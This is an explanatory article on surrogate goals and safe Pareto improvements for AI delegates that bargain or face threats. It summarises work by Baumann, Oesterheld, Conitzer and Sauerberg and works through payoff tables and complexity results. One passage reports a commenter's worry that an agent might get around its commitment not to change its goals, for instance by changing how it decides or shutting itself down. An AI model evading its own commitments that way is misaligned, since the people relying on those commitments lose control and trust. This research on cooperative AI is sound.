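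Reducing Alice's uncertainty would help, but Baumann suspects that a target can influence a threatener's average estimate more easily than the spread around it. The problem also depends on Alice's attitude to risk. If her payoff rises in proportion to vulnerability, only her average estimate matters, and if it rises faster, uncertainty makes the surrogate more attractive. Baumann leaves open whether the payoffs in real threats make the problem serious.

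### Making the surrogate goal believable

Alice chooses her target based on what she believes about Bob's delegate, so Bob might be tempted to announce a surrogate goal without giving it to the delegate. If Alice believed him, the delegate could refuse her surrogate threats and Bob would lose nothing. But if she realizes he is lying, she will threaten his business instead.

Other agents may doubt a surrogate goal even when it is genuine. People usually infer what others value from how they act. If Bob's delegate constantly works to protect his business, Alice can see that it cares about the business. But Bob doesn't want the delegate to spend anything on preventing people from burning money, so Alice sees no sign that it cares about preventing this. Baumann concludes that if behaviour is the main evidence of an agent's goals, a surrogate goal can't be credible without interfering with the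 agent's other goals. The agent could signal that it has the surrogate goal by spending some resources on it, but this reduces the benefit.

He prefers to look for evidence other than behaviour. Developers might build AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect, and a threatener might be able to run an accurate simulation of the target. The Effective Altruism Foundation suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods of proving a statement without revealing anything else. Bob's delegate might use one to show that it has the surrogate goal while concealing how it will respond to any particular threat.

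Once the delegate cares about burned money, it has an incentive to hide this, because anyone who finds out can threaten to burn money. Bob should therefore announce the change before making it, or give the delegate the surrogate goal from the start. DiGiovanni adds that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

### Threateners who ignore the surrogate

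Some threateners won't know about the surrogate goal or won't believe the delegate has it. Baumann therefore suggests adding the surrogate to the delegate's existing goals instead of replacing them. The delegate then responds to a threat against Bob's business as it would have without the surrogate, so Bob is no worse off.

A threatener might also accept that the surrogate is genuine and threaten both goals at once. If the surrogate goal were to prevent murders, a single death threat would target both it and the original goal of staying alive. The surrogate should therefore be something a threatener can't harm by the same act that harms the original goal. Even then, Alice could threaten to burn 10 and run the advertisements as well, at a total cost of 20. If this made the delegate 90% likely to give in, she would expect 43 instead of 32. Bob would expect −65, because the delegate would still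 refuse one time in ten, and he would then lose 200 from the advertisements.

Making the delegate care more about the surrogate doesn't necessarily prevent this, since Alice wants the largest threat she can make. Baumann proposes a surrogate with no upper limit, such as a sphere that the agent considers worse the larger it is. If Bob's delegate cares about how much money Alice burns, she can threaten to burn 20. She again expects 43, but Bob now expects −45.

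### Side effects of the added goal

A delegate that wants to prevent money from being burned might waste Bob's resources when nobody is threatening him, for instance by paying for guards to stop a central bank from destroying worn-out notes. Baumann's simplest remedy is to choose an outcome that almost never happens without a threat, which is why he specifies the diameter of his sphere so precisely.

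Baumann prefers a dormant goal, which takes effect only when somebody makes a threat. The delegate would then be indifferent to ordinary losses of banknotes and would object only when Alice burned money to put pressure on Bob. But it would have to recognise threats, which can resemble ordinary trade. A supplier that says it will stop deliveries unless Bob pays more may just be negotiating a price. Baumann thinks that learning to detect threats reliably could be a critical problem in its own right.

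A dormant goal might let Bob benefit when Alice carries out a threat. He could make the surrogate something he would like to happen, such as a donation to his favourite charity. If the goal were always active, the delegate would try to stop such donations. Baumann describes this variant as particularly brittle.

Carrying out a threat can also have side effects. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes a fight in which one person claims to mind a light tap on the chest more than a punch in the face. Unlike a tap, a punch might knock them out and leave them unable to fight back. The post says such effects are hard to imitate credibly and offers no solution. One of DiGiovanni's other examples may help in some cases. Two agents could agree to simulate a war and accept its result, so that the loser gives up what it would have lost in a real one.

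The surrogate goal may also lead to further surrogates. Bob's delegate now treats burned money as a serious harm, so it has the same reason to protect itself that Bob had. The Effective Altruism Foundation warns that the delegate might adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, then a third, each slightly more attractive to threateners than the last. If each new surrogate raised the chance of giving in by 2 percentage points, the delegate would give in every time after 15 of them.

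Baumann proposes that the agent commit to making no further changes to its goals. A reader who commented on his post objected that the agent might get around this commitment, for example by changing how it makes decisions or shutting itself down to avoid the threats. The same reader suggested choosing a surrogate event that sometimes happens naturally and is easy to prevent, so that the agent would have a reason to keep caring about it even without threats.

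Baumann also points to updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses a whole policy in advance instead of choosing the best action at each moment. Such an agent could respond to surrogate threats as if it had the surrogate goal, without changing what it values, so it would have no new goal to protect.

### Several threateners and several targets

A surrogate that is neutral for one threatener may not be for another. If Bob's delegate treats burning 8 as equivalent to any attack on his business, a threatener whose attack would cost 10 will switch to the surrogate, but one whose attack would cost 6 won't. Bob could instead define the surrogate as burning whatever that threatener's attack would have cost. This follows Baumann's idea of a surrogate goal function, but Bob would need a good estimate of each threatener's costs.

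Surrogate goals can also fail to redirect threats when several people care about the same thing. Suppose Bob's two sisters own shares in his business, and each of the three would pay 20 to protect it. Alice can demand 60 by threatening the business. If each of them has an unrelated surrogate goal, a threat against one surrogate puts pressure on only one person and can get Alice only 20, so she does better by threatening the business.

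They could avoid this by adopting the same surrogate. But people whose interests overlap only partly may not want to share one, because each could then lose resources to threats that would otherwise have targeted only the others. Baumann proposes that everyone instead choose surrogates using a common distance-preserving rule, called an isometric mapping, so that the more similar two people's goals are, the more similar their surrogates will be.

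Getting everyone to use the same rule is a difficult coordination problem, especially because the choice of surrogates is arbitrary. If the agents can't communicate, they may need a choice that each expects the others to make. Some may also gain by departing from the rule. An agent might pick a rare surrogate, hoping that few threateners will target it, or a common one if the others who share it are powerful enough to ban threats against it. Baumann doesn't claim to know how this would turn out.

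Even a single target may need other people's cooperation to adopt a surrogate goal. The person in the fight is unlikely to convince an opponent that they find a tap on the chest worse than a punch, because the opponent judges by what people in general dislike. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* concludes that a large part of the population might have to adopt a surrogate together in such cases, and suggests that this may partly explain why surrogate goals are rare in practice.

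## Safe Pareto improvements through assigned payoffs

Bob adopted his surrogate goal alone and had to rely on Alice to change her threat. Two principals who can coordinate have more control because they can change both delegates' instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what such principals can achieve without predicting how the delegates will play. The principals choose which actions each delegate may take and assign it a payoff for each outcome, but they judge the results by their true payoffs.

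### The Demand Game

The dispute over the oil-rich desert is part of a larger game between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If both raise armies and demand it, they go to war. A country without an army can still send its leader to make a demand, and a clash between two leaders does no harm. But an armed country will invade an unarmed one. The rows are Aliceland's actions, and its payoff comes first in each pair:

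| | Armed demand | Armed restraint | Unarmed demand | Unarmed restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Armed demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Armed restraint** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Unarmed demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Unarmed restraint** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Both armed actions strictly dominate both unarmed ones, so delegates who work with the true payoffs will raise armies. That leaves the four top-left cells, where neither armed action dominates the other and war is possible.

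The two countries can instead forbid their delegates to raise armies, and tell them to treat a clash between leaders as if it were a war. The delegates then face this table:

| | Unarmed demand | Unarmed restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Unarmed demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Unarmed restraint** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The assigned payoffs differ from the true ones only when both leaders demand the desert. The table now matches the top-left cells of the first table, so a delegate should make an unarmed demand exactly when it would have made an armed one.

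| If armed delegates would have chosen | Unarmed delegates choose | True payoffs before | True payoffs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, demand | Demand, demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Demand, restraint | Demand, restraint | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Restraint, demand | Restraint, demand | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Restraint, restraint | Restraint, restraint | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each country gains 4 if there would have been a war, and nothing changes otherwise. In the symmetric equilibrium, war has a probability of 1/16, so each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

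Disarming without changing the payoffs would not be safe. An unarmed delegate with the true payoffs does better by demanding the desert whatever the other delegate does, so both would demand it. Each country would then get 1, which is worse for a country that would otherwise have got 2.

Neither country can safely disarm alone, since the other would invade and get 5. Each therefore makes its instruction conditional on the other's, much as in program equilibrium. Both can submit the same program, which plays the unarmed game if the other program is identical and makes an armed demand otherwise. A country that submits anything else gets at most 0, whereas it would get at least 0 in the unarmed game.

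Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that principals can support any safe Pareto improvement (SPI) with programs like this, provided that the default gives each principal, on average, at least what it could get against an opponent trying to keep its payoff down. Comparing the text of the programs also avoids an endless loop in which each program has to run the other to work out what it would do.

### What "safe" means

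Let Π(*G*) be the outcome that the delegates reach if their principals tell them to play game *G*. The principals are uncertain about Π(*G*) and may be unable to put probabilities on it. Let *H* be a game that the principals create by restricting the actions in *G* and assigning new payoffs. *H* is an SPI on *G* if, for every principal *i*,

*u*ᵢ(Π(*H*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*)) with certainty,

where *u*ᵢ is that principal's true payoff. The SPI is strict if at least one principal also has a positive probability of doing better.

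A principal may have several theories about how the delegates choose, and Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the two games under each theory in turn. If a theory predicts that Bobbesia would get 2 with armies, it also predicts that Bobbesia will get 2 without them. Some outcomes of *H* can still be worse than some outcomes of *G*. Bobbesia might get 0 in the unarmed game when it might have got 2 in the armed one, but none of the theories predicts both results.

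*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* uses a broader definition that covers any change to the players' programs that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever the original programs were. Assigned payoffs are one way to make such a change.

### Outcome correspondence

To show that a change is safe, the principals need to link play in one game to play in another. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a link an outcome correspondence and write it *G* ~Φ *H*, where Φ maps each outcome *a* of *G* to a set Φ(*a*) of outcomes of *H*. It means that if the delegates would reach *a* in *G*, they would reach one of the outcomes in Φ(*a*) in *H*. If Φ(*a*) is empty, the delegates never reach *a* in *G*.

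A correspondence is a claim about particular delegates, so it may be true of one pair and false of another. But some rules of inference hold for any delegates:

- Every game corresponds to itself, with each outcome matched to itself.
- A correspondence from *G* to *H* can be reversed to give one from *H* to *G*.
- Correspondences from *G* to *H* and from *H* to *K* combine to give one from *G* to *K*.
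- A correspondence remains true if it becomes less precise, with more outcomes in each set.
- Any two games correspond if every outcome of the first is matched to all the outcomes of the second, although this says nothing useful.

*H* is an SPI on *G* if and only if there is a correspondence in which every outcome in Φ(*a*) is at least as good as *a* for every principal. If such a correspondence exists, the delegates' outcome in *H* must be at least as good as their outcome in *G*. Conversely, if *H* is an SPI, let Φ(*a*) contain every outcome of *H* that is at least as good as *a* for every principal. The definition of an SPI guarantees that delegates who would reach *a* in *G* will reach one of these outcomes in *H*.

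### Two assumptions about the delegates

The rules can't produce a useful correspondence on their own, so Oesterheld and Conitzer add two assumptions. The first is that delegates never take strictly dominated actions, and that removing such actions doesn't affect what they do. After one removal, another action may become dominated, and the principals can remove it too.

Game theory commonly assumes that players don't choose strictly dominated strategies, but this becomes implausible for delegates if they can make further commitments, appoint delegates of their own or play repeatedly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, a delegate may have reason to cooperate now to encourage cooperation later, even though defecting is dominant in a single round.

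The second assumption is that delegates play isomorphic games isomorphically, once neither game has any dominated actions left. Two games are isomorphic if each player's actions in one can be paired with that player's actions in the other so that

*u*ᵢ(*a*) = λᵢ *u*′ᵢ(*a*′) + *c*ᵢ

for every player *i* and every outcome *a*, where *a*′ is the matching outcome in the other game and λᵢ is positive. The payoffs may therefore differ by a rescaling and a shift, but otherwise they must match exactly.

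The game in which two sides ask for 60 or 40 is not quite isomorphic to the armed part of the Demand Game, because its breakdown payoffs are slightly too low. The assumption therefore doesn't link the two games. They would be isomorphic if a breakdown in the first game left each side with 10.

Some games are isomorphic in more than one way. For example, rock–paper–scissors is isomorphic to itself if rock becomes paper, paper becomes scissors and scissors becomes rock. If the assumption covered every isomorphism, delegates who played rock would also have to play paper in the same game. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume only that the delegates follow one of the isomorphisms. The principals don't need to know which one, because if any isomorphism makes every outcome at least as good for everybody, all of them do.

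In the Demand Game, the first assumption removes the unarmed actions from the original game, and the second matches what is left to the unarmed game with its assigned payoffs. Combining the two steps gives a correspondence from the original game to the new game. This correspondence turns war into a harmless clash and leaves the principals' payoffs unchanged in the other three cases.

The second assumption isn't always necessary. Suppose two delegates play a prisoner's dilemma in which they get 2 each if both defect and 3 each if both cooperate. The first assumption is enough to show that both will defect by default, so principals who allow them only to cooperate have made an SPI.

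In the 2021 conference version, Oesterheld and Conitzer required isomorphic games to have identical payoffs. They considered the broader assumption, which allows rescaled payoffs, extremely plausible but left it out for simplicity. The narrower assumption is enough for the Demand Game.

### Improvements that one principal can make alone

An SPI is unilateral if only one principal restricts its delegate's actions or changes its payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example with two robots that share a resource. Each robot works on project 1 or project 2, and they are more effective on the same project, although their owners prefer different ones. Robot 1 can try to steal the resource or refrain, and robot 2 can control access to it tightly or leave it free. The first payoff in each pair belongs to owner 1:

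| | Control, project 1 | Control, project 2 | Free, project 1 | Free, project 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steal, project 1** | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Steal, project 2** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Refrain, project 1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 5 | 3, 2 |
| **Refrain, project 2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |

Stealing strictly dominates refraining for robot 1. Once robot 2 can expect theft, tight control strictly dominates free access. The robots still have to choose projects, and neither project dominates the other.

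Owner 1 can improve on this by forbidding its robot to steal. Robot 2 then does better by leaving access free, without any new instruction from its owner. But owner 1 also has to change its own robot's payoffs:

| Projects chosen by robots 1 and 2 | True payoffs by default | True payoffs without theft | Robot 1's assigned payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |
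| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 4 |

Owner 2 gets 1 more in every row, so robot 2's incentives for choosing between projects are unchanged. Owner 1 gets 1 more in three rows and 2 more in the other, so with true payoffs robot 1 would have a stronger incentive to choose project 1 than it did by default. The assigned payoffs remove this extra incentive. The robots should then choose the same projects as by default, and both owners do better whichever they choose.

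If only owner 1 can commit, it might prefer to order its robot to refrain and work on project 2, because robot 2's best response then gives owner 1 a payoff of 5, its highest in any row of the second table. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that owner 2 may already be committed to resisting such tactics, perhaps out of a sense of fairness or to protect a reputation for not giving in to coercion. Owner 2 would have less reason to resist an SPI.

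Oesterheld and colleagues describe surrogate goals as a special case of SPIs, and Bob's protection against Alice's threats has much the same structure. When the surrogate threat replaces the default one, Alice still gets 50 if Bob's delegate yields, −10 if it refuses and 0 if she makes no threat. Bob assigns his delegate the same payoffs for both threats, so the two games are isomorphic. A surrogate goal is threatener-neutral if Alice's payoffs match exactly in the two games.

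However, the two assumptions don't show that Alice will make the surrogate threat when both threats are available. She gets the same payoffs from either, so neither strictly dominates the other. To make the surrogate threat strictly better whether the delegate yields or refuses, Bob would have to raise Alice's payoffs to, say, 51 and −9. But she still gets 0 if she makes no threat, so threatening is now more attractive and the match is no longer exact. Rescaling can't fix this, because it would have to leave 0 unchanged, and multiplying 50 and −10 by the same positive number other than 1 makes one of them better for Alice and the other worse.

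This helps explain why DiGiovanni treats a policy that slightly favours surrogate threats as only an approximate SPI.

### How hard it is to find one

The Demand Game has only one SPI worth considering. Other games may have none, or may have several, which raises the question of which one to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has an SPI under their two assumptions is NP-complete, even with two players. A proposed SPI can therefore be checked quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly in large games.

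To find a safe Pareto improvement, the principals first remove dominated actions until none are left, which is easy. They then pair each remaining action with a distinct action from the original game, so that every outcome moves to one that is at least as good for everybody. This second step is hard because there can be so many possible pairings. In the Demand Game, each player can pair the two remaining actions with the original four in 12 ways, which gives 12 × 12 = 144 combinations. If each player had 20 actions and 10 remained, there would be more than 10²³. A large game may still be manageable if only a few actions remain after the first step.

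The proof uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a small network appears inside a larger one. Oesterheld and Conitzer build a game with a part for each network. The actions represent the points in the networks, and one player's payoffs of 1 or 0 show which points are linked.

Removing dominated actions leaves only the part for the small network. An SPI must then move play into the part for the large network without lowering either player's payoff. To do this, it must match every linked pair of points in the small network to a linked pair in the large one, which amounts to finding the small network inside the large one. Additional actions and payoffs ensure that both players use the same matching. A fast method for finding SPIs would therefore also solve the network problem quickly.

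The result assumes that the principals can use only actions from the original game. The problem is much easier in token games, where delegates choose symbols that the principals have promised to turn into actions.

### Choosing a game for other people to play

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* extends the same reasoning to a principal who chooses the rules of a game that other people will play, as an auctioneer does for bidders. The principal might care about all the players, about one of them or only about its own profit. One game is a safe improvement on another if the principal is certain to like its outcome at least as much. If the principal wants every player to do at least as well, a safe improvement is an SPI.

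Suppose the principal can double every payoff in the armed part of the Demand Game and then add 4. War now gives each side −2 instead of −3, and mutual restraint gives each side 6 instead of 1. If only one side makes a demand, it gets 8 instead of 2, and the other side gets 4 instead of 0. The new game is isomorphic to the old one and better for both players in every case. Unlike in the unarmed game, the players act on the actual value of the outcomes to them.

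The principal can also make other assumptions about how play changes between games. Each cell in the next table shows the payoffs in a first game and then in a second. The players do best if both are ambitious, but being cautious is less risky.

| | Ambitious | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambitious** | 8, 8 → 9, 8 | 0, 4 → 1, 3 |
| **Cautious** | 4, 0 → 4, 1 | 7, 7 → 7, 7 |

None of the changes makes ambition less attractive or caution more attractive, so it seems reasonable to assume that a player who would be ambitious in the first game would also be ambitious in the second, while one who would be cautious in the first might do either.

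This isn't enough to make the second game safe. Two cautious players who would have got 7 each might choose different actions in the second game and get only 1 and 3. But if the principal also assumes that the players will reach one of the two equilibria in which they choose the same action, the second game is an SPI, because (8, 8) becomes (9, 8) and (7, 7) either stays the same or becomes (9, 8). *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* uses this equilibrium assumption as an illustration, but describes it as questionable when a game has several equilibria.

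A principal who compares many games must track many such assumptions. The paper represents them as a binary constraint structure, which consists of a list of games, the possible outcomes of each, and a set of constraints. Each constraint rules out certain combinations of outcomes in two of the games. One game is a safe improvement on another if it does at least as well in every scenario that satisfies all the constraints.

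The paper also adds a rule of inference that the earlier work omitted. Under this rule, if one assumption implies that a game will end in outcome 1 or 2, and another implies outcome 2 or 3, then together they imply outcome 2.

Even with this rule, the principal can miss some conclusions. Suppose it believes that each of four games will end in outcome 1, 2 or 3, and that no two games will end in the same numbered outcome. These beliefs can't all be true, because there are four games and only three numbers. But the principal can't derive the contradiction from the rules, since each rule covers at most three games at a time, and any three can have different outcomes.

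With arbitrary assumptions, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. A single scenario in which the first game does worse shows that it isn't a safe improvement, but confirming that no such scenario exists can be very difficult.

The problem becomes much easier if the assumptions are max-closed, meaning that each game's outcomes can be ranked so that whenever an assumption allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows the pair made up of the higher-ranked outcome from each game. The ranking need not reflect anybody's preferences. With max-closed assumptions, applying the rules finds every safe improvement in a given list of games, and does so reasonably quickly. Oesterheld and Conitzer's two assumptions are max-closed, as are the two in the example about ambition.

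This is consistent with the earlier result that SPIs are hard to find. Principals who can assign any payoffs have infinitely many games to choose from, so the search is hard even though comparing two games on a short list is easy. The 2025 paper also extends that result to every SPI that follows from the two assumptions, not just those the original rules can derive.

### Would delegates play isomorphic games alike?

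Oesterheld and Conitzer first show that their two assumptions are consistent. Suppose each delegate has a book that recommends an action for every type of game without dominated actions. The delegate removes the dominated actions from its game, finds the isomorphic game in the book and follows the recommendation. The delegates' books may give different advice, so they can still end up at war, but they will play isomorphic games in the same way.

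Real delegates may not behave this way, because labels can affect how people play. Schelling's focal points, for example, stand out for reasons that a payoff table leaves out. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating such context as part of the game, so that two games with the same payoffs but different contexts might not count as equivalent. They then assume that no relevant context exists. That is a strong assumption in the Demand Game, where one version of a delegate chooses whether to send an army and the other version chooses whether to send a politician.

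A delegate may also know that the assigned payoffs are artificial. Suppose Aliceland's delegate values a clash between leaders at a weighted average of −3, the payoff in its contract, and 1, the true payoff to its country. With equal weights, it values the clash at −1. If it puts more than three quarters of the weight on the true payoff, it values the clash above 0, and demanding the desert becomes its dominant action.

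This could hurt Bobbesia. If the armed delegates would have let Bobbesia take the desert, the default payoffs were 0 for Aliceland and 2 for Bobbesia. If Aliceland's delegate now demands the desert as well, both countries get 1. There is still no war, but agreeing to the change has halved Bobbesia's payoff.

If delegates randomise, the same two delegates in the same game might go to war on one occasion and not on another, so the assumption can guarantee only that the odds are the same in both games. Each country's expected payoff is then at least as high as before, but an unlucky country could still get less than it would have got by default.

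Language models could be sensitive to wording in similar ways. Liang and Xu's buyers and sellers got different shares when they could exchange only numbers, even though the payoffs were the same. A model might also behave less cautiously if the prompt mentions leaders instead of armies. But AI delegates are easier to test than people, because their principals can run copies on both versions of a game many times and compare the results, while a human who has played one version may remember it when playing the other.

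Principals could also build something like Oesterheld and Conitzer's book by writing a program that removes dominated actions, replaces the labels with neutral ones and puts the payoffs on a standard scale before showing the game to a model. Two isomorphic games would then look identical to the model, and it would choose the same action in both if the random numbers it uses were fixed.

The drawback is that context can help delegates reach agreement. A delegate that knows the other firm always takes 60 may ask for 40, while one that sees only the payoffs may ask for 60 and get nothing. Removing the context from both versions makes the comparison between them more reliable, but it may leave the principals worse off than letting their delegates use everything they knew.

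## Safe Pareto improvements through promises about actions

With assigned payoffs, a principal can't easily check whether the other side's delegate really has the promised objective. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that making that promise credible seems to require a detailed view of how the delegate makes decisions, which looks unattainable when the decisions happen in people's heads.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld build safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) from promises about actions. Anyone who observes the game can tell afterwards whether a player kept such a promise, so contracts or reputation can enforce it. They argue that almost any outside enforcement requires breaches to be observable. Everybody keeps their true payoffs, so the principals don't need delegates and can play the changed game themselves. Most of the results still assume that players avoid strictly dominated actions and play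 isomorphic games the same way.

### Giving up actions

The simplest promise is a promise not to take certain actions, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call disarmament. In their example, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract, and each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice is a contract lawyer and can hide loopholes in the text. Bob can limit the damage by insisting on a simple contract, which is less flexible. Adding loopholes is better for Alice whatever Bob does, so Bob expects them and insists on a simple contract.

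Each cell below shows their payoffs in that default case, with Alice's first, and then their payoffs from a complicated contract without loopholes:

| | Bob: low | Bob: medium | Bob: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: low** | 3, 3 → 4, 4 | 3, 4 → 4, 5 | 2, 6 → 3, 7 |
| **Alice: medium** | 4, 3 → 5, 4 | 4, 4 → 5, 5 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 |
| **Alice: high** | 6, 2 → 7, 3 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 |

Alice and Bob each gain 1 in every cell, so the two games are isomorphic and they should make the same demands in each. Alice might promise their friends that she won't use loopholes, if she would lose more standing by breaking the promise than she would gain from the loopholes.

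Sauerberg and Oesterheld treat Alice's promise as sufficient because Bob then has no reason to insist on a simple contract. But with their numbers, once the loopholes are gone, Bob's payoff is the same under simple and complicated contracts, so strict dominance doesn't determine whether he insists on a simple one. The argument works if Bob also promises to accept a complicated contract.

Disarmament alone would fail in the Demand Game, where the true payoffs of the unarmed actions have a different structure from those of the armed ones.

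Deciding whether a particular disarmament is an SPI is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, even if only one of two players gives up a single action. The graph isomorphism problem asks whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every case in polynomial time, which grows manageably with the size of the problem, but they commonly believe that the problem is easier than the NP-complete ones. Deciding whether a game has any disarmament SPI is NP-complete.

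### The Seaway Dispute

With token games, players can use outcomes they would never reach by default. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each country claims either the full seaway, including the part in the other's established territory, or only the disputed part. It makes its claim either by sending its navy or by making an announcement.

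| | Full, announce | Full, navy | Partial, announce | Partial, navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full, announce** | 2, 2 | −1, 8 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| **Full, navy** | 8, −1 | −50, −50 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| **Partial, announce** | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Partial, navy** | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If only one country claims the other's territory, it faces international outrage and gets −10. Announcing a partial claim therefore strictly dominates both kinds of full claim, which leaves the four bottom-right cells. In this reduced game, a country that uses its navy beats one that only makes an announcement, but if both use their navies, they go to war.

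If each country expects to get 5 by sending its navy against an announcement, they can't agree on a single outcome or lottery, because the highest total in the table is 7 and so no agreement gives both more than 3.5.

They can instead agree to play a token game. Each country secretly writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The words have no effect in themselves, but the countries have promised to turn each pair of words into actions in the original game. They choose those actions so that a payoff of *v* in the reduced game becomes 0.6*v* + 2:

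| | Token announce | Token navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Token announce** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| **Token navy** | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

Suppose country 1 writes "navy" and country 2 writes "announce". By default they would have got 5 and 0. They now draw lots. With probability 2/3, both claim the full seaway, country 1 with its navy and country 2 by announcement, for payoffs of 8 and −1. With probability 1/3, they swap roles. On average, country 1 gets

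(2/3) × 8 + (1/3) × (−1) = 5,

and country 2 gets (2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 8 = 2. The gain comes from the full claims, which give the two countries a total of 7 instead of 5 when one uses its navy and the other an announcement.

If both write "announce", they make partial claims by announcement 20% of the time and use each of the two unequal full claims 40% of the time, which gives each of them an average of 3.2. If both write "navy", they toss a coin to choose between partial claims by announcement, worth 2 to each, and a war over the disputed part, worth −10 to each, which gives each of them an average of −4.

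The countries promise a war on a coin toss, rather than no war at all, because war has to remain likely enough to deter them as much as it did before. If two "navy" tokens gave each country more than 2, writing "navy" would be the dominant action and both would do it. A country that would have got 5 could then end up with less.

The token game has the same structure as the reduced game, so the countries should write down whatever they would have done by default. All four outcomes are at least as good for both countries as the ones they replace. In the mixed equilibrium, for example, each country chooses "navy" with probability 3/13 in both games, and its expected payoff rises from about 1.54 to 2.92.

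### Keeping the promises

A token outcome can give a country a strong reason to break its promise. If the lottery requires country 1 to announce a full claim while country 2 sends its navy to claim the full seaway, country 1 gets −1. If country 1 announced a partial claim instead, it would get 10 and country 2 would get −10. The penalty for breaking the promise must therefore reduce country 1's payoff by more than 11. In a commercial dispute, a court or the risk of losing a valuable reputation might provide a large enough penalty, but it is less clear what would do so between countries.

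The rest of the procedure is easier to secure. Players who are far apart can use a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope whose contents they can't change. For the lottery, they can use public randomness or combine two strings of random bits, one from each player. They have to draw the outcome jointly because nobody could check a lottery that one player ran in private.

The payoffs in the Seaway Dispute are averages, so a country that would have got 5 for certain might draw the outcome worth −1. Players can avoid this with a pure token game, in which each pair of tokens leads to one outcome. In an earlier version of the paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that pure token games deliver their payoffs exactly, but lotteries make many more improvements possible.

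### When a token game can help

If lotteries are allowed, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a game has a token game SPI. For two players, the answer depends mainly on which outcomes of the reduced game are already Pareto optimal, meaning that no outcome or lottery in the original game would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

A token game can't change the payoffs of a Pareto optimal outcome, because it could raise one player's payoff only by lowering the other's. It also has to change each player's payoffs by a rule of the form *mv* + *b*. If this rule leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves all of them unchanged, so two Pareto optimal outcomes with different payoffs rule out an SPI of this kind. If the reduced game has several outcomes and none is Pareto optimal, as in the Seaway Dispute, an SPI always exists. If exactly one is Pareto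 optimal, whether an SPI exists depends on where each player's payoff from that outcome falls among their other payoffs.

The game in which two sides ask for 60 or 40 fails this test because all three agreements are Pareto optimal, so no token game can improve on it. The Demand Game fails for the same reason. Its delegates would still treat a clash as a war if they had assigned payoffs, but players in a token game respond to their true payoffs and would notice that a clash had become less harmful.

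Conversely, the Seaway Dispute has no SPI through assigned payoffs of the kind used in the Demand Game, so neither approach can replace the other. No other single outcome gives country 1 at least 5 and country 2 at least 0, so the delegates can't do better in that case.

For pure token games, the search takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed. With two players, knowing where at most three of the payoff pairs are mapped is enough to determine both straight lines, so an algorithm can try all the possibilities. The time grows somewhat faster when the number of players can vary. The problem becomes NP-complete if the game is given in a compressed form, such as a list of only the nonzero payoffs.

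### Acting on a revealed default

Players can sometimes show what they would have done in the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of a player who is known to plan on following the advice in a forthcoming paper. Once the paper appears, everyone can see the player's default action and check whether the player kept a promise based on it.

If all players can reveal their defaults, they can promise to replace any outcome with a better one. In the 60-or-40 game, they could promise that each will ask for 40 if both would have asked for 60, and otherwise leave the result alone. An SPI of this type exists whenever at least one outcome of the reduced game isn't Pareto optimal, which an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Because the promise links each default outcome to a new one, the players don't need to assume anything about isomorphic games.

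But the default has to be a fact that the players can't change. If they only report what they would have done, each does best to report 60, which gets them 50 if the other player also reports 60 and 60 if the other reports 40. A player who would have got 60 because the other would really have chosen 40 could then get only 50.

If only one player can reveal a default, finding an SPI is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. It may be harder still, because the player has to rule out every way the other side could match the old game to the new one and leave somebody worse off. In the example of the two robots, Owner 1 could make such a one-sided promise by having its robot refrain from stealing but work on whichever project it would have chosen while stealing.

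### How burning money can create an improvement

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study token games in which players can also promise to destroy some of their own payoff. Destroying payoff can keep a player's incentives as they were, though it doesn't directly help anyone.

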